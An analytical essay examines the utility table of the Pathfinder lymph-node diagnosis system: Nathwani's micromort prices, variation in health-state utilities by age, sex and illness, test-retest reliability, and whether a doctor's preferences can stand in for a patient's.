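Each component can be reused in many entries. If, to use invented figures, a delay in treating Hodgkin's disease counts as 300,000 micromorts and a course of antibiotics as 5, then mistaking Hodgkin's disease for cat-scratch disease adds 300,005 micromorts to the harm of the disease, and Nathwani doesn't have to answer a new question about it. If every entry could be split this way, 36 classes would need only 3 × 36, or 108, answers. Heckerman and Nathwani report that they avoided more than 80 percent of the direct assessments, which leaves up to about 260, presumably because some pairs of diseases couldn't be split this way.

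The formula assumes that a delay is equally harmful whatever the wrong diagnosis was. That is reasonable if the doctors do nothing useful for the patient in the meantime. But if they treat one lymphoma as though it were another, and the drugs act on both, the patient loses less than someone sent home with a diagnosis of mononucleosis. Adding Lᵢ and Tⱼ would then overstate the harm.

Where the formula builds the rest of a row by adding to its diagonal entry, Dᵢ, that value appears in every entry of the row and so doesn't affect which diagnosis the doctors choose. Nathwani thought carefully about the diagonal entries in the first round, but in these rows the choice depends instead on the harms of delay and of needless treatment.

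The first table took Nathwani about 20 hours, working with two people trained in decision analysis, or a little under two minutes for each of the 676 entries. The second took about 60 hours. If it needed at most 260 direct answers, the average was around 14 minutes per answer, including the time spent on grouping and splitting. By comparison, Nathwani assessed the 13,736 probabilities for the later version of the program in 39 hours, or about ten seconds each. Heckerman valued his own and Nathwani's time at a combined $400 an hour, so the second table cost $24,000. Heckerman and colleagues accept that, ideally, someone would assess the utilities of every patient whose case goes through such a system, but consider this far too slow and expensive. They chose Nathwani as the "one representative patient" whose utilities Pathfinder's table holds.

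### Ten dollars or twenty for a micromort

The accounts differ on Nathwani's small-risk value of life. In 1988 Heckerman gave it as $10 million, or $10 per micromort. By the following year, Heckerman and colleagues were using $20 per micromort, and the papers of 1991 and 1992 give $20 million. Inflation can't be the reason, because the later figure is in 1988 dollars. The descriptions of how they obtained the two values are almost word for word the same, and neither explains the change. Nathwani may have answered the questions again when they built the second table, in which case his value doubled within about a year, or someone may have corrected an error in the first table.

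The $100 he would pay to avoid antibiotics is worth 10 micromorts at the first price and 5 at the second. The price affects only the entries that came from dollar answers. It doesn't alter the choice between two minor errors, because both losses change by the same factor, or between two errors whose losses came from the pill question, because neither loss changes. It matters when the doctors have to weigh a minor harm against a small chance of a grave one.

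For example, if missing syphilis is 20,000 micromorts worse than treating it promptly, the probability threshold for giving antibiotics is 0.00025 when the drugs' harm is set at 5 micromorts and 0.0005 when it is set at 10.

However, a patient whose probability lies between the two thresholds loses very little from the wrong choice. If the antibiotics are really as bad as 10 micromorts but the table lists 5, the doctors will treat such patients when they should leave them untreated. At the lower threshold, treatment has an expected loss of about 10 micromorts, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.00025 × 20,000, or 5. The mistake therefore adds at most 5 micromorts to the patient's expected loss, and less at higher probabilities. In general, an error in a minor harm can't raise a patient's expected loss by more than the size of the error.

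The price per micromort also affects Pathfinder's advice on what to examine next. The program compares the value of a test's information with the test's cost, which Heckerman and colleagues converted from dollars into chances of death. A $200 laboratory test costs 10 micromorts at the later price and 20 at the earlier one. If the information is worth 15 micromorts, the program recommends the test only at the later price. This matters mainly for expensive tests, since looking for another feature under the microscope costs almost nothing.

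### A price checked mostly at large risks

Howard's model can use a person's answers about consumption, lifespan and gambles to derive what they would pay to avoid a risk of death, but Nathwani found it easy enough to give the amounts directly. He did this for chances of death ranging from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. Dividing each payment by the risk gave a series of values for his life. These agreed with a single value to within a factor of 2, and Heckerman took the median.

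The risks in the questions run from 50,000 down to 1,000 micromorts, but Heckerman says that payments are typically proportional to risk only below about 1,000. Nearly all the questions therefore fell in the range where, under the model, payments are not proportional to risk. A person who followed the model would pay less than proportionally at the larger risks, so dividing those payments by the risk would underestimate the small-risk value of life.

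In Howard's base case, the man's small-risk value is $2.43 million, so by simple proportion he would pay $121,500 to remove a 1-in-20 risk. Under the formula, with American male death rates of the 1970s, he would pay roughly $90,000, about a quarter less. The gap is larger for someone whose value of life is higher relative to his income. An error of about a quarter is smaller than the factor-of-2 scatter in Nathwani's answers, so it would not make the price unusable. The scatter also made the check too coarse to show whether his answers followed the model or simple proportion.

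To fit a value of $20 million, Nathwani's answer for the 1-in-20 risk had to be around $1 million, and no less than $500,000. These are large sums for a pathologist in 1988 to pay out of his own future consumption. He may have been able to afford it, or he may have scaled up his answer for a smaller risk without considering where the money would come from. If he scaled it up, his answers agree because he multiplied correctly, and their agreement is little evidence of what he would really pay.

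At the low end, the antibiotics came out at 5 or 10 micromorts, at least a hundred times smaller than the smallest risk in the check. The model implies that the price per micromort stays the same at these smaller risks, but Heckerman did not test this on Nathwani. An error here would again affect the entries that came from dollar answers, and the possible loss to a patient is again small.

### A healthy man's price for states of illness

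Nathwani gave his price as a healthy man, although the table describes what happens to sick people. The healthy price can be defended because the pill restores the person to full health, so each micromort in the table is a one-in-a-million chance of losing a healthy life. Converting a sick person's dollar answer into micromorts requires knowing how much a dollar matters to them in illness compared with health. If it matters equally, the healthy price is the right one, even though the sick person's remaining life may be much shorter or less pleasant.

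Illness can make a dollar worth more or less to a patient. Suppose a patient's income falls so far that each dollar matters twice as much as before. If the patient would still pay $100 to avoid the antibiotics, that is twice the sacrifice it would be in health, so at Nathwani's later price the drugs should count as 10 micromorts instead of 5. If a patient is too ill to enjoy spending money, each dollar matters less, and the drugs should count for fewer micromorts.

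Both effects are small for a mild infection that lasts a few weeks. They could be strong for lymphomas, but in those rows the dollar answers add only a little to losses of hundreds of thousands of micromorts. Using the healthy price therefore causes little error in the table. Heckerman warned about this price at a different step, where he converted the results of the evaluation from micromorts back into dollars. The price multiplies the entire result in that step, so a patient whose price was half of Nathwani's would get half the dollar benefit.

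### The entries that rest on the pill question alone

The next table shows how four typical errors depend on the two kinds of question. The micromort values are the invented figures used earlier, and each is the loss that the error adds to the loss from the disease itself.

| True disease | Diagnosis | Source of the figure | Added loss at $20 per micromort | Added loss at $10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
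| Viral infection | Cat-scratch disease | Dollars | 5 | 10 |
| Hodgkin's disease | Cat-scratch disease | Pill, plus dollars for the antibiotics | 300,005 | 300,010 |
| Hodgkin's disease | Mononucleosis | Pill | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Mononucleosis | Hodgkin's disease | Pill | 20,000 | 20,000 |

None of the three problems with the price affects the last two rows. Those rows determine whether a patient who may have Hodgkin's disease starts chemotherapy, and they depend entirely on Nathwani's answers about imaginary pills. Heckerman and his colleagues describe checking his prices for consistency, but they don't describe checking these answers, either by repeating the questions or by also asking for a time trade-off.

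An error here is far more serious. Suppose that Nathwani, like many people, overestimated small chances of death. He would then accept too small a risk of death to avoid needless chemotherapy, and his answer would understate how bad he thinks it is. His answer about a missed lymphoma involves larger probabilities, which people tend to underestimate if anything, so it would not understate that loss in the same way. The threshold for treatment would be too low, and the table would favour chemotherapy too often.

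Suppose he answered 20,000 micromorts for needless chemotherapy but would have said 40,000 after more thought. The table's threshold for treatment is a 6.25 percent probability of Hodgkin's disease, so the doctors treat the patient with a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's and a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis. With the higher figure, the threshold is 40,000/340,000, or 11.8 percent, and they should wait, because the expected loss is 36,000 micromorts with treatment and 30,000 with waiting. An error of a factor of 2 in the price of a micromort could add at most 5 micromorts to the syphilis patient's expected loss, while the same error in one answer about the pill adds 6,000 to this patient's.

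## Why utilities differ between people, and how much one person's answers shift

Suppose two people answer the pill question about needless chemotherapy, and one says 20,000 micromorts and the other 40,000. They may differ in how much they would mind the treatment, or either might have given either figure, depending on the day and how the question was worded. If the difference is real, any stand-in for a patient needs to have similar preferences. If it is noise, even the patient's own answer is a poor guide, and a better choice of stand-in won't help much.

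In 1988 Heckerman expected a person's age, sex and state of health to influence their utilities for the results of a lymph-node biopsy. All three are on the patient's chart, so if they account for most of the real differences in utilities between people, finding a suitable stand-in should be easy.

### Age and the years left to lose

Howard's model uses a small-risk value of life to price small risks of death. With everything else as in his base case, this value is $2.67 million at age 15, $2.43 million at 25 and $2.16 million at 35. It falls only 19 percent from 15 to 35, although at the American death rates of the 1970s a man of 35 could expect about a third fewer remaining years than a boy of 15. The model measures length of life against the person's own life expectancy, so immediate death is a total loss at any age. Part of the remaining drop comes from the annuity, since a lump sum buys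 an older man a larger yearly income.

These prices affect only the minor entries of the utility table. For a viral infection diagnosed as cat-scratch disease, $100 to avoid the antibiotics equals about 37, 41 and 46 micromorts at the three ages. Differences of this size rarely change a diagnosis.

Age matters far more when doctors miss a case of Hodgkin's disease, because the delay may take half a century of life from a patient of 25 but only a few years from a patient of 80. The pill question puts both losses on the same scale by comparing each with the years the patient would otherwise have. Other illnesses have the same effect as old age, since a patient with heart failure, for example, also has few years to lose.

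The next table illustrates this with invented figures for four patients. Missing Hodgkin's disease lowers the chance of a cure by 40 percentage points, and a patient who isn't cured dies after four years. Needless chemotherapy is as bad as losing three months of healthy life. One patient also wants children and would accept a 3 percent chance of death to avoid sterility and a higher risk of later cancers. Each patient values all their remaining years equally. A patient with N years left therefore loses 0.4 × (N − 4)/N from the missed diagnosis and 0.25/N from the needless treatment, which costs the patient who wants children an additional 0.03.

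| Patient | Loss if doctors miss Hodgkin's disease (micromorts) | Loss from needless chemotherapy (micromorts) | Threshold for treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 25, 50 years left, not worried about late effects | 368,000 | 5,000 | 1.3% |
| Aged 25, 50 years left, wants children | 368,000 | 35,000 | 8.7% |
| Aged 80, 8 years left | 200,000 | 31,000 | 13.5% |
| Heart failure, 5 years left | 80,000 | 50,000 | 38.5% |

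With a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease and a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis, both 25-year-olds should start treatment, and the other two should wait. Remaining lifespan changes both entries, because a short life expectancy reduces the loss from a missed cancer and makes three bad months a larger share of the time left.

Some evidence suggests that people measure ill health against the years they expect to have. Essink-Bot, Stuifbergen and colleagues (2007), in *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations*, analysed answers from 187 people in the Rotterdam area, in three groups with average ages of about 22, 47 and 62. Each person valued the same six descriptions of ill health. In one round of time trade-off questions, they chose how many years of their own remaining life expectancy to give up. All three groups gave up about the same share, although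 the oldest group had a much shorter life expectancy. The comparison could have missed a difference smaller than about 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1, so it doesn't exclude a modest effect of age.

### Sterility, later cancers and the patient's sex

The two 25-year-olds in the table differ only in how much they mind the late effects of treatment, and minding them more raises the threshold from 1.3 to 8.7 percent. The late effects count in the cell for mononucleosis diagnosed as Hodgkin's disease, where the patient didn't need the treatment. An 80-year-old has little reason to worry about them, because sterility no longer matters and a cancer that appears decades after treatment would come too late to affect them.

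A patient's sex matters mainly in this cell too. Chest radiotherapy raises a young woman's later risk of breast cancer, which is rare in men. Men can usually store sperm quickly before treatment, whereas storing eggs takes longer and requires a procedure. But a chart that gives a patient's age and sex doesn't show whether they want children, and in this example that wish accounts for 30,000 of the 35,000 micromorts.

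Hansen, Stavem and Rand (2021) note in *Time trade-off with someone to live for* that some respondents also consider the family they already have when answering time trade-off questions, even though the task is hypothetical. A parent of small children may refuse to give up years that a childless person of the same age and sex would trade away. For the lymph-node table, the same parent might accept a lot of needless treatment to reduce the chance of a missed cancer.

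### Adaptation to illness

A person's health also affects their utilities because people adapt to illness. They learn to manage it, take up activities they can still do and sometimes change their idea of a good life. Healthy people who imagine the same illness tend to think of what they would lose at first. If this explanation is right, patients should give ill health a higher utility than healthy people do.

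On average, patients give states of health only slightly higher utilities than other people do. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies that included both groups, and patients' utilities were 0.05 higher in the time trade-off and 0.04 higher on rating scales. Nearly all of the time trade-off studies asked both groups about a written description, and the gap in those was only 0.02. In the three where patients valued their own current health, it was 0.24. Peeters suggests loss aversion rather than adaptation as the cause, although either would produce this pattern. Loss aversion here means that people put a higher value on a state once it is their own.

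The standard gamble showed no significant difference between patients and others, but Peeters suggests that the method may conceal differences that exist. Most people dislike gambling with their lives, so everyone's answers cluster near the top of the scale. The lack of a significant difference therefore may not mean that people agree on the main entries in Pathfinder's table, which come from a standard gamble.

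Very old patients show some of the most striking signs of adaptation. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) put time trade-off questions to 414 patients in four American hospitals. Only 31 percent rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet 69 percent would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health. Survivors who were asked again a year later would give up slightly less time. Tsevat suggested adaptation as the reason in the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*. His team had earlier found that patients with HIV or AIDS gave stable answers even as their disease progressed.

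Adaptation to the disease has little effect on the choice of diagnosis, because it raises every entry in the disease's row by about the same amount. But adaptation to the late effects of treatment can lower the threshold for treatment. If the 25-year-old who wants children would put the late effects at 15,000 micromorts instead of 30,000 after living with them for some years, the threshold would fall from 8.7 to 5.2 percent.

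It isn't obvious which figure the doctors should use. A patient waiting for the biopsy result has had no chance to adapt to sterility, so even their own answer may overstate how bad it would be in ten years' time. But the patient has to decide now, and someone who badly wants children may not accept "you will get used to it" as a reason to count the loss as half as bad.

### How much age, sex and health explain

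Studies that measure these effects usually ask many people about identical descriptions and see how much of the variation in the answers each characteristic accounts for. Essink-Bot and colleagues did this for all the answers of their 187 respondents, who had used a rating scale and two versions of the time trade-off. These were the main sources of variation:

| Source | Share of the variance |
| --- | --- |
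| Which state of health the description gave | 36.8% |
| Age group | 0.2% |
| Respondents who gave higher or lower answers throughout | 11.1% |
| Respondents who reacted differently to particular states | 8.9% |
| Respondents who answered differently under particular methods | 17.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.2% |

Age explains almost none of the difference between people's utilities, and the researchers found no significant differences by sex, respondents' own health or whether they had children. People did differ in how they used the time trade-off. Some gave up many years to avoid almost any health state, and others gave up hardly any. One group of 27 people valued one of the states 0.43 below the average, while another group of 22 valued a different state 0.50 above it. Neither tendency was related to any characteristic the researchers recorded.

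Larger surveys do detect effects of age and sex. Dolan and Roberts, in *To what extent can we explain time trade-off values from other information*, used answers from about 3,000 people in the United Kingdom and found that age, sex and marital status mattered most of the characteristics they examined. van Nooten, van Exel and colleagues (2015), in *“Married with children” the influence of significant others in TTO exercises*, list the same three from earlier research and add how long people expect to live. Even the characteristics that matter most may explain very little, however. Essink-Bot and colleagues cite an earlier large survey in which age had a detectable effect but accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of the variance.

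Even the direction of the age effect is uncertain. In one study reviewed by Essink-Bot and colleagues, utilities fell by 0.02 for every ten years of the respondent's age, while two others found that older people gave higher utilities. *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease*, on an inherited disorder that can damage the heart and kidneys, reports that age significantly affected the utilities of two health states that included a stroke, but not those of the other states. Neither the respondents' gender nor their current health significantly affected the utility of any state.

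Sex also has a small effect. In *Utility values for specific hepatic encephalopathy health states*, 200 members of the British public valued stages of a brain disorder caused by liver disease. For the second most severe stage, men gave an average utility of 0.51 and women 0.46. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.23 within each sex, so sex accounts for about 1 percent of the variance. In *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons* (Bijlenga, Birnie and colleagues, 2011), 81 Dutch people valued the outcomes of complicated pregnancies. Sex explained 1.2 percent of the variance in their time trade-off answers, and age explained 0.4 percent.

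In a national survey of older Americans, women and people who rated their own health less favourably were more likely to give up years of life for perfect health (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010, *Trading years for perfect health*). On average, respondents considered 6.9 healthy years as good as ten years in imperfect health. The standard deviation was 3.5 years, so answers varied widely even among people of broadly similar age.

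The hospital patients over 80 were also similar in age and all ill enough to be admitted, but their utilities had a standard deviation of 0.28. Most would give up almost no time for excellent health, but 6 percent preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health. Tsevat and colleagues found few clinical or demographic characteristics that predicted the answers. Patients' ratings of their quality of life correlated only 0.28 with their utilities, accounting for about 8 percent of the variance.

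The closest comparison to a needless course of chemotherapy comes from the men who had recovered from testicular cancer. Stiggelbout and colleagues chose them partly because they were a fairly uniform group, with a very good prognosis and an average age of 31. Their standard gamble answers for two years of life that began with six months of chemotherapy still had a standard deviation of 0.18, or 180,000 micromorts. For the ten-year description, it was 0.13.

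These small percentages leave out the main way age affects a lymph-node table, because in most of the studies everybody valued the same state for the same length of time. A 25-year-old and an 80-year-old may agree on how bad a year of illness is and still lose very different amounts from a missed cancer. The studies show that age and sex are weak predictors of people's tastes, but not that a doctor can ignore how many years a patient has left.

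### The same person asked twice

Some of the variation that age and sex don't explain comes from each person's answers shifting over time, rather than from lasting differences between people. Researchers can estimate how much by repeating the questions after a few days or weeks. They usually report a coefficient that is near 1 when people repeat their first answers and near 0 when the first answers don't predict the second.

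Bijlenga and colleagues repeated some of their questions after 3 to 16 days. For the time trade-off, the test-retest coefficient was 0.46 overall, with 0.74 for women who had recently had a complicated pregnancy, 0.51 for members of the public and 0.24 for obstetric staff, even though the staff knew the conditions professionally. These groups were small. The coefficient also compares changes in the answers with their overall spread, so it can be low because a group's answers are close together, even if they changed little.

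*Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* gives a test-retest coefficient of 0.67 for the standard gamble. In this study, 21 people in Lebanon answered again three to four weeks after their first interview. Their average utility changed by only 0.009, but the reported statistics imply that the changes in individual answers had a standard deviation of about 0.22. If both interviews were equally noisy, the random error in each answer had a standard deviation of around 0.15, or 150,000 micromorts. Six of the 21 also changed their minds about which of two very bad states was worse.

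Even these coefficients probably overstate the method's reliability. They pool answers about mild and severe states, so a person who values a mild state above a severe one on both occasions raises the coefficient, even though this doesn't show that their individual preferences are stable. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* avoids this problem by looking at each part of a health questionnaire separately. Respondents completed an online exercise twice, which produced 36 utility losses per person each time. Agreement between the two sets was poor for 23 losses and moderate for 12, but the group averages differed by only 0.004 on average.

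An average can stay stable even when most respondents change their answers, because increases and decreases offset each other. Pathfinder's table records one person's answers, so random errors that would cancel out in a survey of hundreds affect every patient in the same way.

Nathwani's errors may have been smaller, because he worked on his table for many hours, whereas the Lebanese respondents valued eight states in a single interview. Errors also tend to be smaller for mild outcomes, where answers are close to 1 and have less room to vary. But the table's entries for mild outcomes are typically small too, so a small error can still matter. An error of 20,000 micromorts would be trivial in the entry for a missed lymphoma, but it could double the illustrative figure for needless chemotherapy or reduce it to zero.

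### The same person asked in a different way

A person's answer can shift more when the form of the question changes than when the same question is repeated. Balázs and Brodszky (2026), in *Do we agree on health state outcomes?*, reviewed 12 studies that compared the time trade-off with other methods in the same people. The average difference from the standard gamble and rating scales was only 0.01, but individual differences were much larger. In a Chinese study of 343 patients with psoriasis, the time trade-off gave utilities 0.03 lower than the standard gamble on average, but about 95 percent of individual differences fell between 0.50 lower and 0.44 higher. For 57 Norwegian patients with epilepsy, the range was 0.25 lower to 0.22 higher.

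The period in the question also affects the utilities people give. Essink-Bot and colleagues asked the same respondents to trade years out of ten and out of their remaining life expectancy. For the mildest state, with some difficulty in usual activities and moderate anxiety, the average utility was 0.80 over ten years and 0.70 over a lifetime, so the implied loss was half as large again over the longer period. In both versions, when one description was at least as good as another in every respect and better in some, respondents gave it the lower utility about 15 percent of the time, a mistake that no preference can explain.

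A pathologist who answers questions about a "Hodgkin's disease" row knows the name of the illness, which seems to affect the answers people give. Peeters found a smaller gap between patients and others in studies that named the illness than in those that only described its effects. This is weak evidence, because only three studies left out the name, but it suggests that people who see the name may draw on ideas about the disease that aren't in the description.

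Interviewers may influence the answers too. Two members of Stiggelbout's group interviewed the testicular cancer patients. When patients weighed certain years of health against an even gamble, their average answers corresponded to about 3.4 years with one interviewer and about 4.5 with the other. The two interviewers saw different patients, so the difference could be due to chance. Time spent on the task may also matter. In the Fabry disease study, people who took longer over the survey gave lower utilities to every state.

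Some of these errors are systematic, because the tendency to overestimate small chances of death pushes most people's answers in the same direction. Repeating the pill question won't reveal this bias, because a person may misjudge the risk the same way every time, and averaging over many people won't remove it. The bias is weakest for chances near one half, so a question with an even gamble, like the one about certain years of health, can be used to check an answer about a small risk.

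### Would a stand-in of the same age, sex and health be enough?

Some people's preferences differ by far too much for noise to explain. An 80-year-old patient who would give up most of a year for two good weeks has different preferences from one who would give up nothing, whatever day they are asked. The evidence is less clear for two people nearer the middle. In Essink-Bot's data, differences between respondents that persisted across methods made up 20 percent of the variance, while differences that appeared only under a particular method, together with unexplained variance, made up about 40 percent. By that measure, a single answer reflects the method and the occasion about twice as much as it reflects the person.

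A rough calculation shows what this means for a stand-in. Let n be the standard deviation of the random error in one answer, d that of the real differences between people, and R² the share of those differences that age, sex and health explain. If a patient gets the utility given by a stand-in of the same age, sex and health, the typical error is

√(n² + 2d²(1 − R²)).

The patient's own answer has a typical error of n. The 2 is there because the patient and the stand-in can each differ from the average person in their own group.

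If n is 0.15, as in the Lebanese interviews, and the real differences are equally large, the patient's own answer is off by 0.15 and a random person's by 0.26. How much matching reduces that error depends on R². In Essink-Bot's data, age accounted for about 2 percent of the consistent differences between respondents, so matching on it would leave the error at 0.26. In Bijlenga and colleagues' time trade-off data, age and sex explained 1.6 percent of the variance and other consistent differences between respondents explained 4.8 percent, which makes R² about a quarter. Matching would then reduce the error to 0.24, still well above the 0.15 for the patient's own answer.

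This calculation covers only tastes, and matching a stand-in to the patient on tastes alone helps little. Matching on the consequences of each diagnosis helps more. If doctors used a table filled in for an 80-year-old or a patient with heart failure, they would leave untreated some 25-year-olds who ought to have chemotherapy. They could prevent that mistake by choosing a stand-in with a life expectancy similar to the patient's, or by keeping the same stand-in and adjusting the years in the calculation.

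Neither would help distinguish two patients who look the same on paper. The men with testicular cancer varied greatly in how they valued distant years compared with near ones. Offered an even chance of ten healthy years or immediate death, one man would have accepted a single guaranteed year instead, while another would have wanted seven. The researchers found no link between this attitude and age, education or occupation. Men who had had chemotherapy seemed more cautious, but this could have been due to chance.

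Such differences can change the advice. In the earlier example, the 25-year-old who wants children valued all 50 remaining years equally and had a treatment threshold of 8.7 percent. Suppose instead that the patient favors the near future as strongly as the most cautious of those men, whose exponent r was 0.30. Dying after four years instead of 50 then loses 1 − (4/50)^0.30, or 0.53, of the value of the whole life, instead of 0.92. The loss from a missed diagnosis drops from 368,000 to about 212,000 micromorts, and if the harm of needless chemotherapy stays the same, the threshold rises to 14 percent. At a 10 percent probability of Hodgkin's disease, this patient should wait, while the first patient, who has the same age, sex, health and wish for children, should start treatment.

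A stand-in who knows the patient personally might do better than a stranger who matches the patient's chart. Tsevat and colleagues tested this by asking the very old patients' surrogate decision makers to predict the patients' answers. The predictions were only 0.05 too low on average, but one in five surrogates underestimated the patient's utility by 0.25 or more. The researchers concluded that doctors should ask very old patients directly. The retest results suggest asking the important questions more than once. If the errors on separate occasions are independent, averaging four answers reduces the typical random error from 0.15 to about 0.08.

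## Whether a doctor's preferences match a patient's

In Pathfinder, Nathwani, a doctor who specialised in the diseases on the list, stood in for the patient. Heckerman wrote that Nathwani's expertise made his first answers differ significantly from a typical patient's, and took steps to correct them.

### The expert's biases and their correction

Heckerman gave three reasons for the difference. Experts like to distinguish diseases that have the same treatment and prognosis, because research into new treatments depends on it. They are also embarrassed by wrong diagnoses and worry about lawsuits.

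A doctor's interest in research adds losses to the utility table where there should be none, such as for mistaking one type of Hodgkin's disease for another that has the same treatment.

Embarrassment adds a similar penalty to every wrong diagnosis, however harmless. In the earlier example, needless chemotherapy costs the patient 20,000 micromorts and a missed Hodgkin's disease 300,000, so doctors should treat when the probability of Hodgkin's disease is above 6.25 percent. If the pathologist adds a penalty of e micromorts to both errors, the threshold becomes

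(20,000 + e)/(320,000 + 2e).

A penalty of 15,000 raises it to 10 percent, and a very large penalty raises it towards 50 percent. A pathologist who minded embarrassment enough would therefore name the most probable disease, which is the simple rule the utility table was meant to improve on.

Fear of liability can have the opposite effect. If the pathologist mainly fears lawsuits over missed cancers, only the loss assigned to a missed cancer increases. Adding 100,000 micromorts to that loss lowers the threshold to 4.8 percent, so more patients get chemotherapy they don't need.

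Heckerman told Nathwani to ignore all three considerations and to imagine that he himself had the disease. This is a sensible remedy, since a patient's professional reputation doesn't depend on the diagnosis. But Heckerman didn't report how much the answers changed, so we can't tell how much of the bias this removed. One instruction may not have been enough. Heckerman also remarked that experts in a consultation are hypersensitive to diagnostic errors, including errors that don't matter to the patient, because their integrity is at stake.

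The remedy also leaves the rest of the expert's life unchanged, since the expert imagines being ill but not being the patient's age. Nathwani answered as a man of his own age and income who was in good health. By the formula used earlier for patients of different ages, a doctor with 30 years left to live who doesn't want more children would lose about 347,000 micromorts from a missed diagnosis and 8,000 from needless chemotherapy, which gives a threshold of 2.3 percent. The 25-year-old who wants children had a threshold of 8.7 percent. If the probability of Hodgkin's disease is 5 percent, chemotherapy is the better choice by the doctor's utilities, but the young patient should wait.

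Familiarity with illness is harder to judge. Nathwani knew the treatments and their results far better than most patients do, but pathologists work mainly with tissue and seldom see how people live with a disease after diagnosis.

### Choosing, recommending and predicting

A doctor can stand in for a patient by saying what they would want if they had the disease, as Nathwani did. A doctor can also recommend what the patient should do, or predict what the patient would say if asked. These three answers may differ, since a doctor who would refuse chemotherapy might still recommend it to a patient and expect the patient to hesitate.

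Heckerman's reasons for using Nathwani's own preferences were practical. Nathwani was reasonably familiar with the consequences of right and wrong diagnoses, and the two men already worked well together. For future experiments, Heckerman suggested asking a clinician, who might know better what a "typical" patient wants. The table would then contain the clinician's predictions of a patient's preferences instead of the clinician's own preferences, though it isn't obvious who is typical when patients differ so much.

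There is a reasonable case for using a doctor in one of these ways. Doctors know what the outcomes involve, whereas most people have to imagine them from a short description. Doctors are also available. Nathwani spent about 60 hours on his second table, which no patient waiting for a biopsy result could do. Using a single table also keeps the advice consistent and lets an evaluator compare two versions of a program using the same preferences, but a table from someone who isn't a doctor would have the same advantage. It isn't clear that doctors and nurses give steadier answers than patients. In the Dutch pregnancy study, obstetric staff reproduced their earlier answers less well than recent patients did.

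Howard, whose model lies behind the price per micromort, objected on principle that only the individual, or an agent the individual has chosen, may use such preferences to make decisions. On this view, even a doctor who guesses a patient's wishes perfectly has no right to act on them without the patient's consent. A patient who says "do whatever you think best" gives that consent, but may get a choice they wouldn't have made themselves. The patients whose biopsies went through Pathfinder had not chosen Nathwani as their agent, and probably few knew he existed.

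Howard's rule is about decisions, so it doesn't obviously forbid an evaluator from scoring programs with Nathwani's table. But the scores may determine which program doctors use, and then Nathwani's preferences would affect patients. Even when a patient has consented to an agent deciding for them, the agent needs an accurate idea of what the patient wants.

### Doctors and patients on living with a colostomy

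Surgeons who remove a rectal cancer sometimes have to create a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990), in *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?*, asked five groups to value life with a colostomy, using the standard gamble among other methods. One group of patients had colostomies after surgery, and another had received radiotherapy and had no colostomies. The third group was physicians and surgeons who specialised in rectal cancer, and the other two were healthy people.

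The patients with colostomies and the doctors gave living with a colostomy significantly higher utilities than the patients without one did. Boyd and colleagues then applied these utilities to a simplified choice between surgery with a colostomy and radiotherapy without one, and the differences substantially affected the expected value of each treatment.

The doctors' utilities make surgery look better than it would to a patient choosing a treatment, who doesn't have a colostomy yet. The doctors agreed with people who lived with a colostomy, so the argument for using the doctors' utilities depends on whether those people know best.

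*Misremembering colostomies?* casts some doubt on that. It reports a survey of 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public. The former patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower utility than the current patients did, although both groups had lived with one. The former patients may have remembered it as worse than it was, or the current patients may have had reasons to see it more favorably. In either case, firsthand knowledge doesn't lead everyone to a utility as high as the one Boyd's doctors gave.

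Later studies mostly support Boyd's finding that doctors mind a colostomy less than the patients who may need one. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, reviewed 37 studies, including three on this choice. In Harrison's 2008 study, 103 Australian patients would give up an average of 34 percent of their remaining life to avoid an operation that removes the rectum and leaves a permanent colostomy, compared with 14.3 percent for the 264 physicians. For someone who values all years equally, these are losses of 340,000 and 143,000 micromorts.

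Kennedy (2018) asked 50 Canadian patients and 363 physicians when they would accept monitoring of a low rectal tumour instead of surgery. Patients would tolerate up to a 20 percent chance that the tumour grew back, while physicians would tolerate only 5 percent. Patients would also accept a five-year survival rate as low as 60 percent, but physicians wanted at least 75 percent.

In Solomon's 2003 study, whether patients or physicians would sacrifice more to avoid a colostomy depended on the method used to ask them. The 110 patients and 146 physicians compared a small local operation with one that leaves a colostomy. With the time trade-off, patients would sacrifice more than physicians to avoid the colostomy, 17.2 percent against 13.4. With the standard gamble, physicians would sacrifice more, 9.5 percent against 2.7. Many patients may have disliked gambling with their lives. Pathfinder's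 main entries come from a standard gamble, so studies that used another method may be misleading about the direction of a doctor's error.

### What doctors choose for themselves and what they recommend

In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel and colleagues (2011) presented American primary care physicians with a choice between two treatments. They randomly assigned some physicians to imagine being the patient and others to advise one.

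In the first scenario, the patient had colon cancer, and both treatments cured 80 percent of patients without complications (MJA InSight+, 2011). With one treatment, a further 4 percent survived with complications and 16 percent died within two years. The other led to fewer complications but more deaths. Of the physicians choosing for themselves, 37.8 percent took the treatment with more deaths, while 24.5 percent of those advising a patient recommended it. This scenario drew 242 replies, a response rate of 48.4 percent (Khan, 2011, *When the doctor is a patient*). In a second scenario, about avian flu, 698 physicians replied. Of those choosing for themselves, 62.9 percent took the option with more deaths, while 48.5 percent of those advising a patient recommended it.

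The colon cancer result is odd in terms of expected utility. Under either treatment, 20 percent of patients die or have complications, so the treatment with more deaths is better only for someone who thinks the complications are worse than death. Some doctors may think so. But Ubel and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so differences in the doctors' settled preferences are unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, imagining oneself as the patient makes complications more frightening.

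Heckerman's remedy, which put Nathwani in the patient's role, may therefore have reduced his professional biases but introduced an exaggerated dread of side effects. That dread would lower the utility of needless chemotherapy in the table and raise the threshold for treatment. The study included no patients, so it can't show whether the doctors' choices for themselves or their recommendations are closer to what patients want.

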